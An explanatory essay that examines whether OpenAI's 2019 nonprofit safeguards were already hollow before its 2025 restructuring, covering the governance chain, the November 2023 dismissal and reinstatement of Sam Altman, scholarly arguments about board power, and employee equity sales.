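# Whether OpenAI's 2019 safeguards were already hollow before the 2025 restructuring

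## The safeguards of 2019 and the dispute over them

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in Delaware in 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit that would advance artificial intelligence for the good of humanity, in their words "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In March 2019 the nonprofit's board created a for-profit company under it to raise money from investors, with rules meant to keep profit secondary. In October 2025 OpenAI converted that company into a public benefit corporation and dropped or narrowed several of the rules.

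How much the public lost in the 2025 restructuring depends on how much the 2019 safeguards still constrained OpenAI by then. Some critics believe the safeguards were already hollow, meaning that they existed on paper but nobody could use them, or they didn't affect OpenAI's conduct, when they conflicted with money or growth. OpenAI needed enormous sums of capital, its staff held equity, and ChatGPT had made it a consumer business, so in their view the restructuring only recorded what was already true. Others believe the safeguards still constrained OpenAI and that losing them matters.

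The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. The for-profit operating business beneath it was first a partnership, then a limited liability company, and is now a corporation called OpenAI Group PBC.

### Why a charity set up a company

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders first expected donations to be enough. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) lists $137 million in cash gifts, plus computing credits from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI's researchers then found that the most impressive systems used the most computing power, and in 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion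 to build AGI. A charity can borrow and accept gifts, but it cannot sell shares.

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling, and anything above the ceiling belonged to the nonprofit. About 100 people worked there at the start. OpenAI wrote that it would concentrate on new technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to create safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. None of the new rules forbade commercial products, however. OpenAI later said that by 2020 it had to show that its technology could bring in revenue before it could raise more capital, so it built its first product.

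Control ran down a chain of companies, which the nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz traced in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024). TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes much the same chain in September 2025, a month before the conversion.

| Entity, from the top down | Its part in the chain |
|---|---|
| Board of directors | Governs the nonprofit |
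| OpenAI, Inc. | The charity; owns all of OpenAI GP LLC |
| OpenAI GP LLC | A management company with the power to run everything below it |
| OpenAI LP, later a holding company | Pools the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors other than Microsoft |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | The capped-profit company; the holding company owns the majority, Microsoft a minority |

Investors put their money in at the two lowest levels, which gave them no seat on the board at the top. In March 2019 the board had eight members. Altman, Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and the other five were outsiders. One of the outsiders was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors.

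### The six safeguards

OpenAI described most of the safeguards in its March 2019 announcement. It also included two of them, nonprofit control and the priority of the mission, in the documents that investors and employees signed.

1. Nonprofit control. The nonprofit's board governed the for-profit through OpenAI GP LLC. It could manage the business directly, where a large shareholder could only have elected the people who did.

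2. The mission-first duty. The for-profit's operating agreement ranked the mission and the Charter above any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI printed the rule in big purple boxes at the front of its paperwork. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of the companies in which members held their interests, opens with such a notice. The notice ranks duties to the mission and the Charter above "any obligation to generate a profit". It also warns members that there may never be a profit, and lets the company put all its cash flow into research without owing them anything.

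3. The profit cap. Each investor or employee could receive at most an agreed multiple of the sum invested. For the first round the multiple was 100, and OpenAI expected to set it lower in later rounds. Above-cap profits belonged to the nonprofit.

4. Limits on directors' financial interests. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes in the for-profit at any one time. Where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including on any payout, only directors without a stake could vote.

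5. The AGI exclusion. OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and kept it out of Microsoft's licence. The March 2019 announcement does not mention this rule, but Altman listed it among OpenAI's protections when he testified to Congress in May 2023.

6. The stop-and-assist commitment. The Charter provides for the case in which a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first: "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". In the 2019 announcement OpenAI added that it would merge with such an organisation even if investors got nothing.

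These rules differed in legal force. Ownership secured the nonprofit's control, while the mission-first duty, the cap and the limit on Microsoft's licence rested on contract. Stop-and-assist was a public promise, with some contractual weight because the operating agreement named the Charter's principles alongside the mission. Relying on contract had a weakness, because the outsiders who signed the mission-first clause were investors and employees, who would have had little reason to sue if OpenAI favoured profit. OpenAI also kept room to revise the design. In its 2019 announcement, it warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes" just before calling itself committed "legally and personally" to the mission.

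### Who could enforce them

OpenAI's nonprofit was subject to charity law as well as the contracts. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their care and loyalty to its purposes. Generally, only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of these duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter. For OpenAI, this meant the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds charitable assets.

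Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by lawyers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, pointed out in a May 2025 letter to both attorneys general that they would lose their power over the business if the nonprofit gave up its own. The attorneys general supervise the charity's directors, so they could hold the directors to account for what the for-profit did only while the directors managed it.

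Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have a looser duty. In Delaware they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Only shareholders can sue over how they do so, and courts rarely second-guess them.

The arrangement of 2019 lasted about six and a half years:

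- March 2019: OpenAI announces OpenAI LP. Microsoft invests $1 billion later in the year.
- November 2023: the nonprofit's board dismisses Altman as chief executive and takes him back within days. Most of the directors who removed him leave.
- December 2024: OpenAI proposes a PBC that would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would keep shares and pursue charitable work in fields such as health and education.
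- May 2025: OpenAI (2025) reverses part of the plan after talks with the two attorneys general. The nonprofit will stay in control; the profit cap will still go.
- October 2025: OpenAI completes what it calls its recapitalization, after both attorneys general agree, on conditions, not to object. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) bears the date 27 October, a day before the closing.

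### The case that the safeguards were hollow

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the phrase "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments. A shareholder with a tiny fraction of the votes feels little responsibility for the outcome and sells to whichever bidder promises the most profit. Boards anticipate this and pursue profit themselves to deter bidders. OpenAI had no public shareholders and no takeover market, so the theory needed adapting to fit it.

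*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts it by looking at who held the equity. OpenAI could not pay its researchers or its cloud supplier, Microsoft, enough in cash, so it paid them partly in claims on future profit. These were the people and the company it could least do without. The 2019 rules protected the board from ordinary investors, who had little power over it anyway, but not from "superstakeholders", who could cripple the enterprise by leaving. On this reading, the board kept all its legal powers but could not use them without risking a walkout. The main evidence is the events of November 2023, though the chapter presents its reconstruction of them as speculation. The chapter also argues that a PBC would probably not have prevented the drift, which makes the legal form OpenAI chose in 2025 a secondary matter.

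Other academics have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. Roberto Tallarita argued in 2023 that even with creative governance, the profit motive would be hard to restrain in a business that needs so much cash. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir call the influence of public-interest directors at such firms "largely symbolic".

In January 2024, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the nonprofit had come under the "effective control" of its own for-profit, and if so to seek the nonprofit's dissolution. *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status*, by the group's president, Robert Weissman, cited the investor pressure that preceded Altman's return, the departure of directors who had voted him out, and the observer's seat that Microsoft received afterwards. Public Citizen later declared outright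 that the nonprofit had "long ago abandoned its nonprofit purpose and mission".

Weissman wanted the nonprofit's assets to pass to other charities at full value. His letter argued that this value should include an unusually large premium for control, because a buyer freed from the mission-first clause could run the business for profit. That is a good argument about price, but it assumes the clause still restrained whoever controlled the business, which makes it hard for his side to argue that the clause was already hollow.

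### The case that they still bound OpenAI

Not For Private Gain (2025) made the fullest statement of the opposing view in its first open letter to the attorneys general, published in April 2025. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and nonprofit leaders. They wanted the nonprofit to keep control, and argued that no amount of money could serve its purpose better than control of a leading AI company. Fortune reported that a separate coalition of California charities, foundations and labour groups focused instead on whether the nonprofit would get fair market value for what it gave up.

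The signatories argued first that the plan of December 2024 would eliminate an enforceable duty to the public. Under the 2019 structure, the people in charge owed that duty, and two public officials could sue them to enforce it. Under the plan, only shareholders could sue, and their financial interests conflict with the duty. The signatories also quoted Altman, who told Congress in 2023 that the structure "ensures it remains focused" on OpenAI's long-term mission. He had described each of its safeguards, which were nonprofit control, the directors' duties, the independent board, the caps and the reservation of AGI. The signatories asked why arrangements that were important to the mission in 2023 had become obstacles to it in 2024.

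In a brief supporting a lawsuit by Musk, another group of former employees called the structure a "fundamental safeguard" and said it had been critical to attracting and keeping talent. This suggests that employees cared about more than their equity, at least those who joined early and have since left.

Not For Private Gain's table lists all six safeguards as in force. The table only describes what the documents provided, so someone who believes in amoral drift could accept all of it. Better evidence for the signatories' position came a few weeks later, when OpenAI abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control, partly, it said, because of its talks with the attorneys general. At least one legal consequence of being a charity was therefore strong enough to change a major corporate decision. But that pressure came from outside the board, so it is weak evidence of whether the directors would have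 acted on their own.

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the Not For Private Gain campaign judged the final settlement contrary to the charitable mission but much better than the original proposal. By September 2026 the campaign was calling the surviving protections "notably weaker" than the old ones and, after a run of security incidents at OpenAI, more important than ever (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

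### The case that the directors had too much power

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026), both at Harvard, argue that mission-minded directors may do too much, whereas the usual worry is that they will do too little under financial pressure. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, answered to no investor and had no financial incentive tied to the mission's success. Fried and Reiter call people in this position "agents without principals".

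Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to a board of independent directors who chose their own replacements. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company selling the ice cream in Israel. The dispute hurt Unilever badly, and in 2022 it let the licensee go on selling there permanently. The directors had harmed the investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same two failures at OpenAI in 2023: the board endangered the whole company, and Altman stayed while several of the staff most concerned with safety eventually left.

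This does not fit well with either of the other positions, because a board that can nearly destroy a company has more than symbolic power, but a power that produces the opposite of its purpose is not much of a safeguard. Fried and Reiter also think the 2025 structure largely reproduces the old one, which would make the restructuring a smaller change than either its critics or its defenders suppose. Two firms are weak evidence for a general rule, as they partly concede, and they leave open whether society is better off with such directors at OpenAI. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

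### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's *Our structure* says the for-profit has "always been governed and controlled by the nonprofit" and that the Foundation still controls it. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, adds that Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board and negotiated at arm's length, that every investor accepted that profit came second, and that there was no support for the claim that employees backed Altman in 2023 for the sake of their shares. If all this is right, the safeguards were never hollow, and the 2025 restructuring changed little about who controls the company.

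The letter was advocacy, addressed to an official whose consent OpenAI needed, and parts of OpenAI's own record count against it. The plan of December 2024 would have put the PBC in charge of the business, so control continued because OpenAI changed course. In that same plan, OpenAI complained that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The complaint makes sense only if the structure was constraining someone. In the letter to California, OpenAI reported that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the unconventional equity, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changes to the structure.

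The courts have not ruled on the substance of the dispute. Musk sued Altman and OpenAI, claiming among other things that they had breached a charitable trust. Fortune (2026) reported that a jury found against him in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

### Three tests for a hollow safeguard

Much of this dispute comes from people answering different questions. A lawyer who finds that a clause is valid and a journalist who finds that nobody ever invoked it can both be right. The three tests below, which none of the parties proposed, are meant to separate these questions.

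A safeguard passes the use test if someone could have used it against the pursuit of money or growth. Besides a valid clause, this requires a person who holds the power, knows enough to see when it applies, and can survive the consequences of using it. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz had this in mind when they wrote that even the most careful structure fails unless the directors carry out their duties.

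A safeguard passes the record test if it changed a decision that outsiders can identify. At the trial of Musk's suit, for example, Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit committee that oversees model safety, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to Not For Private Gain. The test is strict and will miss some effects, because a rule that stops people from proposing a deal leaves no trace and most of OpenAI's internal record is private.

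The price test is whether anyone paid or fought to remove the safeguard, since investors do not normally spend money to remove a rule that costs them nothing. According to The Fletcher School, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 was to become debt unless the company converted to a form without profit caps. The test has a weakness, since investors may simply prefer ordinary shares that they can understand and sell, which is the reason OpenAI gives.

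A safeguard can pass one of these tests and fail another. The cap did well on price, but a limit on distant profits could matter greatly to investors without having altered any decision so far. Stop-and-assist has the opposite problem. The promise requires nothing of OpenAI until a rival comes close to AGI, so nobody has much reason to pay for its removal before then. The board's power to dismiss the chief executive is the hardest to score, because the directors used it in November 2023 but gave way five days later.

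## The board's power to dismiss the chief executive, tested in November 2023

The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023 and took him back on 22 November. Whether that week shows that nonprofit control was hollow depends on what the directors had the right to do, why they gave in, and whether a better-prepared board could have held out.

### The board's position in law

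OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders who could vote its directors out. Fried and Reiter read its certificate of incorporation to mean that the directors were its only members and that only members could elect or remove directors. Microsoft owned 49% of the operating company but had no vote on who governed it.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors apparently had no obligation in running the for-profit except to carry out the nonprofit's mission. They find no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in someone else's interest) that would have stopped the board from harming investors. Investors received a written warning of this, which advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

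Dismissing a chief executive is one of a board's most ordinary powers. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson (2024) note in *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* that in corporate law the chief executive acts as the board's delegate, and serious doubts about his candour can be grounds for dismissal. OpenAI's directors needed a majority vote to dismiss Altman, but they didn't have to prove that he had broken a contract or put anyone in danger.

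In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman (the chair), Sutskever and three outsiders. The outsiders were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. Sutskever later testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman. The board therefore had the formal power to dismiss Altman throughout, but for much of that time nobody could have assembled the votes.

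### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had both complained about Altman to the outside directors. At the directors' request, Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo, mostly from screenshots Murati had given him. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), which covered the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, the memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unfit for developing safe AGI. Sutskever sent it only to the three outside directors, using a form of disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, he would have found a way to make them disappear.

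In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) dates the formal decision to Thursday 16 November, when Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive.

The board told Altman of his dismissal by video call at noon on Friday. It also removed him and Brockman as directors, and Brockman resigned from the company the same day. The board's public statement accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion, got a few minutes' notice. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, issued a statement supporting Murati and the partnership.

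Over the weekend, the venture firm Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for Altman's return. Fried and Reiter report that Microsoft also pressed for it privately. Nadella disputes this, and according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement and was trying to stabilise OpenAI.

OpenAI's managers also turned against the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who was at the meeting, identified her as Toner. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were not among them. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner said soon afterwards that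 a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she called an intimidation tactic.

The directors considered giving up OpenAI's independence. According to Sutskever, they held a call that weekend with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea but said the other directors were much more supportive. The proposal soon failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

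On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. It told staff that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, and Microsoft offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

On Monday nearly the whole staff threatened to do so unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatures out of 770 employees that day, while Field writes that more than 750 people signed "within days". Both figures may be right if people kept signing after Monday, and both exceed nine in ten employees. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal, as *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust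 CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported on Monday morning.

The board gave way on 22 November and reinstated Altman as chief executive, but he did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

### Why the directors acted

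OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself. The firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

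Two months later, Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of major decisions and of internal safety procedures. They had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's unusual structure would work, but now concluded that no company can reliably govern itself under the pressure of profit and that governments would have to regulate AI firms.

Both women expanded on this in recorded testimony at the 2026 trial. Toner said that Altman had not given the board candid and complete information about the safety risks of OpenAI's products, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. One of her examples was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023 without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to examine risky models. Altman had told the directors that the model did not need a review. McCauley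 described "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behaviour and said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them.

The review and the former directors disagree less than they seem to. The directors said they could no longer tell whether Altman was building something too dangerous to release, because their information came through him. They did not accuse him of doing so. McCauley testified that the nonprofit had a structure built to resist investor pressure, but, as Piedmont Exedra reported, it depended on the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed. A board that meets occasionally and relies on the chief executive for information can keep all its legal powers and still not know when to use them.

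Other witnesses made the dismissal seem less principled. Murati testified that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), but she described her concerns as "completely management related". Sutskever conceded that much of his memo came from Murati, that he had not checked it with the people involved, and that he did not know first-hand whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. Altman denied that the board had fired him for lying. He attributed the firing to miscommunication and lost trust, Local News Matters (2026) reported.

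### Why they gave way

Sutskever said he voted to reinstate Altman because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he told the court. In his earlier deposition, he denied having worried about his own equity.

The directors did not anticipate the revolt. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The WilmerHale review likewise found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, and that they had acted without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. Nadella testified that he could get no clear explanation from the directors and called it "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

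Toner laid much of the blame on Murati, who had supplied a good part of the case against Altman and was then in charge of the company. Murati did not tell her staff that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to make the dismissal look legitimate before she would stay on as interim chief executive, and did not see that her own support would have made it look legitimate. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In messages that Field reports, Murati told Altman early on Monday that she hoped Nadella could help undo Shear's appointment.

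Many employees had a financial reason to sign the letter, because they held equity whose value depended on the company's survival. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, said at the trial that she signed because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

### Does the reversal prove that control was hollow?

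The argument from these events to a hollow safeguard has four premises:

1. The board used a power it really held, and used it for the sake of the mission.
2. It reversed the decision under pressure, without being persuaded that the decision was wrong.
3. The pressure came from people and companies with money at stake.
4. Any later board that tried the same thing would face the same pressure and give way too.

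If all four hold, the nonprofit's control was hollow.

Nobody seriously disputes that the board had the power to dismiss the chief executive. No court set the dismissal aside, and OpenAI's own review found that it was within the directors' discretion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify on nonprofit governance, said that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. OpenAI's defenders can also fairly say that neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a veto. But this only partly answers whether the safeguard was hollow, because a hollow safeguard also exists on paper.

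It is less clear whether the directors acted for the mission. They were defending their ability to supervise, which the mission needed, but they were not refusing a lucrative deal or holding back a profitable product. The dismissal is therefore poor evidence of how the board would have acted if it had to choose directly between safety and revenue.

The claim that the board backed down against its judgment fits Toner and McCauley, who have defended the dismissal ever since, but it fits Sutskever poorly. He came to think that OpenAI's collapse would be worse for the mission than Altman's return. A director who cared only about the mission could have agreed, because staff who moved to Microsoft would have continued their research in a company with no nonprofit above it. This makes the reversal easier to defend, but it doesn't make the safeguard much stronger, because anyone who can credibly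 threaten to take the staff elsewhere can make backing down the choice that best serves the mission.

One reply is that the directors settled rather than lost. Investors could not outvote them, and nobody could legally force them to resign. The two sides did bargain. Altman's messages show D'Angelo looking for a board both sides could accept, and Altman and Nadella turning down one version. The old board got something in return: D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman lost his for four months, and a law firm examined what had happened.

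Altman testified that his key condition for returning was that the old board be replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me". Musk's lawyer pressed him on whether he had also wanted Nadella to approve the new directors, according to *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026). The jury saw messages in which Altman and Nadella discussed candidates. A chief executive who can insist on a different board before he returns has gained a good deal of power over the people meant to supervise him, even if every director signed the settlement freely.

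Money was plainly part of the pressure from investors, since Thrive and the others stood to lose what they had put in. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a competitor: "We wanted to hang on to the band." The staff's motives are harder to determine. Nearly everyone signed the same letter, whatever their reasons, so the letter alone cannot show that equity decided the matter. Campbell's testimony shows that at least one safety-minded employee signed for reasons close to the board's own.

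The weakest premise is that any board would have failed. OpenAI's board gave the company's main partner a few minutes' warning and offered the public one vague sentence. It made Murati interim chief executive without securing her support, and replaced her two days later. A board that had interviewed more witnesses, published examples and appeared alongside an interim chief executive who backed the decision might have kept a large part of the staff. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, so there was some time to prepare.

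Some of that clumsiness was hard to avoid, however. The directors kept the plan secret because they feared that Altman would stop them if he heard of it, so they could not question more of his subordinates or sound out Microsoft. Better preparation would not have stopped Microsoft from offering every employee a job. A more competent board would probably have done better, but it is impossible to say whether it would have won.

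The new board inherited the same legal powers, including the power to dismiss Altman. But of the directors who had been willing to use that power, only D'Angelo remained, and Campbell testified that she worried the replacements lacked the same kind of safety experience. Musk's lawyer asked Altman, who by then sat on the nonprofit's board again, whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman resisted the question, then said that he had "no present intent of doing so". However, Altman is one of eight directors, and the other seven could remove him without his vote.

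### Fried and Reiter's argument that the board had too much power

The analysis so far assumes that the danger is a board too weak to act, but Fried and Reiter reach the opposite conclusion.

Fried and Reiter start from a conflict built into OpenAI's structure. OpenAI raised money from investors who wanted a profit, then let self-appointed directors, whom Fried and Reiter call guardians, decide how much of that profit to give up for the mission. An ordinary company can motivate its directors by tying their pay to the share price. Benefit to humanity has no comparable measure, so a company cannot reward guardians for pursuing it well. Fried and Reiter argue that, with no such incentive and no investor able to replace them, guardians may take drastic steps that harm the investors and the mission at once. They call this "double trouble".

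Fried and Reiter count the arrangement as a failure only because, in their view, the mission suffered as well as the investors. If the directors had sacrificed the company's value to make AI safer, the structure would have worked as designed. As evidence of harm to the mission, they cite Altman's return, the directors' own departure, and the eventual loss of Sutskever and Murati, whom press reports described as among the most safety-minded people at OpenAI and who left to found competing firms. They write that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe as a result".

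Fried and Reiter allow that the board may simply have disliked Altman, but say the damage would have been the same. They doubt that directors whom investors could appoint and remove would have let either this crisis or the one at Ben & Jerry's happen. OpenAI's board could also do more damage than the directors at Ben & Jerry's, who could speak for the brand's social mission but could not direct its money or staff.

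Fried and Reiter think a company that wants such directors should copy Anthropic, where a supermajority of stockholders can remove the guardians. They admit that guardians who know investors can fire them are more likely to do too little.

The part of the argument about investors is sound. Nearly all the employees were ready to leave, and because OpenAI's value lay mostly in its people, it could have lost most of that value in a few days. But the danger came from the employees' threat to leave and Microsoft's offer to hire them, not from any order by the directors to close the company or dismiss the staff. The directors were able to start the crisis but couldn't control how it ended, so the same facts also support the view that the board had too little power, rather than too much.

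The half of the argument about the mission is weaker. Sutskever left in May 2024 and testified that he had a new vision better suited to a new company. Murati stayed until later that year. Fried and Reiter say only that the crisis may have caused or hastened these departures, and Murati described her complaints as purely about management, which fits poorly with the argument's portrayal of her as a champion of safety. The loss of three directors who had pressed for more oversight harmed the mission more directly, and the board plainly caused that loss itself.

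Directors who answered to investors would probably have avoided the crisis by never dismissing Altman, but that would have left the complaints about his candour unaddressed. Fried and Reiter's remedy protects the company from a reckless board, but it gives up much of the reason for having an independent one.

Toner and McCauley drew almost the opposite lesson from the same week. They thought the pressure to make a profit had overpowered the directors and that the state should step in. Fried and Reiter thought nobody had been able to restrain the directors and that investors should have a way to remove them. Both pairs agree that the board failed to achieve its aim.

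### What "hollow" can mean here

In November 2023 the board could exercise its power to dismiss the chief executive, so the power was not hollow in that sense. Four directors removed him against the wishes of the company's largest investor, and it took an organised campaign to bring him back. The effort investors and Microsoft made to reverse the decision suggests that the power was more than a formality.

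The word "hollow" fits better if it refers to the result of the dismissal. The board could dismiss Altman, but it could not run OpenAI without him unless enough of the staff agreed to stay, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The 2019 rules could hardly have protected the directors against a mass resignation, since no charter can require 770 people to stay.

Other uses of the board's control might have succeeded where this dismissal failed. Delaying a model or refusing a contract does not make employees choose between their leader and the directors, and might not have provoked the same revolt. But the crisis may have made such steps harder. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson warned that a board that reverses itself mainly because of outside pressure almost always loses credibility, and that the staff's apparent success could embolden employees elsewhere to defy their own boards.

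## Employee equity and the staff's stake in growth

The employees who threatened to resign in November 2023 worked for the for-profit, and OpenAI paid them partly in claims on its future profit. If those claims explain why they sided with Altman, any board that put the mission ahead of growth could expect the same revolt. But if they had other reasons, a board with a better case might have persuaded them to stay.

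### Profit participation units

In 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff from the nonprofit to the new for-profit, partly to attract people with what it called "startup-like equity". Rose Chan Loui, a scholar who traced OpenAI's chain of companies, said in the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that the move left "not a lot of people standing up for that nonprofit".

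Employees received profit participation units, which were rights to part of the for-profit's future profits, instead of ordinary shares or stock options. Sherwood News compares them to profits interests, which normally give the holder a share only of the growth in value after the grant. That would explain why, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024), employees had to tell the US tax authority with every grant that their units had a fair market value of $0. On this reading, new units paid nothing unless OpenAI's value rose after the grant.

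The profit cap is harder to determine for employees than for investors. An investor's cap was a multiple of the sum invested, but employees generally invested nothing. According to Newsday (2026), Greg Brockman testified that he had invested none of his own money, though his stake was worth nearly $30 billion. The figure that circulated among job applicants was ten times the value of the units when OpenAI granted them, which would limit the payout on a $2 million grant to $20 million.

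It is doubtful that a tenfold cap applied to everyone. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online note on the public evidence, reports that OpenAI negotiated caps investor by investor, and its author could not work out the employees' terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the earliest holdings gained more than a hundredfold. A tenfold cap would have prevented that gain, unless early employees had a higher cap or the figure includes growth after OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025.

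### How tender offers turned units into cash

OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so employees depended on tender offers to sell their equity. OpenAI found investors, agreed a price with them, and decided who could sell and how much. By June 2024 it had held three of these sales, starting in mid-2021. CNBC reported that in at least two of them, current employees could sell up to $10 million each, while former employees could sell only up to $2 million, usually months later.

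The valuations for the first two sales below come from *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The terms of the third come from Goldman's *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (2024). For the October 2025 sale, RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale* (2025) gives the total, and *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* gives the unit price. The Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026) reported the latest sale.

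| Sale | OpenAI's valuation | What buyers took |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2023 | About $29 billion | Outside investors bought employees' units |
| November 2023 to March 2024 | About $80 billion | Thrive Capital bought employees' units |
| December 2024 | $157 billion | SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion at $210 a unit |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | Thrive, SoftBank and others bought $6.6 billion at about $430 a unit |
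| August 2026 | $852 billion | OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion |

An employee free to sell 10,000 units would have received $2.1 million for them in December 2024, or about $4.3 million in October 2025. By waiting those ten months, she would have gained about $2.2 million, slightly more than the units had been worth in December.

OpenAI's valuation more than tripled over those ten months, while the unit price only doubled. Part of the gap probably comes from new shares, which add to a company's valuation without making the old ones worth more. Business Today's *OpenAI employees cash out billions as AI boom creates new tech millionaires* (2026) also gives a lower valuation for October, about $400 billion, which would narrow the gap.

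The earlier jump in valuation, from $29 billion to $80 billion, matters most for November 2023. *Amoral Drift* describes it as a gain of nearly 300% for employees, but the two valuations imply a gain of 176%. If unit prices kept pace, units worth $1 million in the spring of 2023 were worth about $2.8 million by early 2024.

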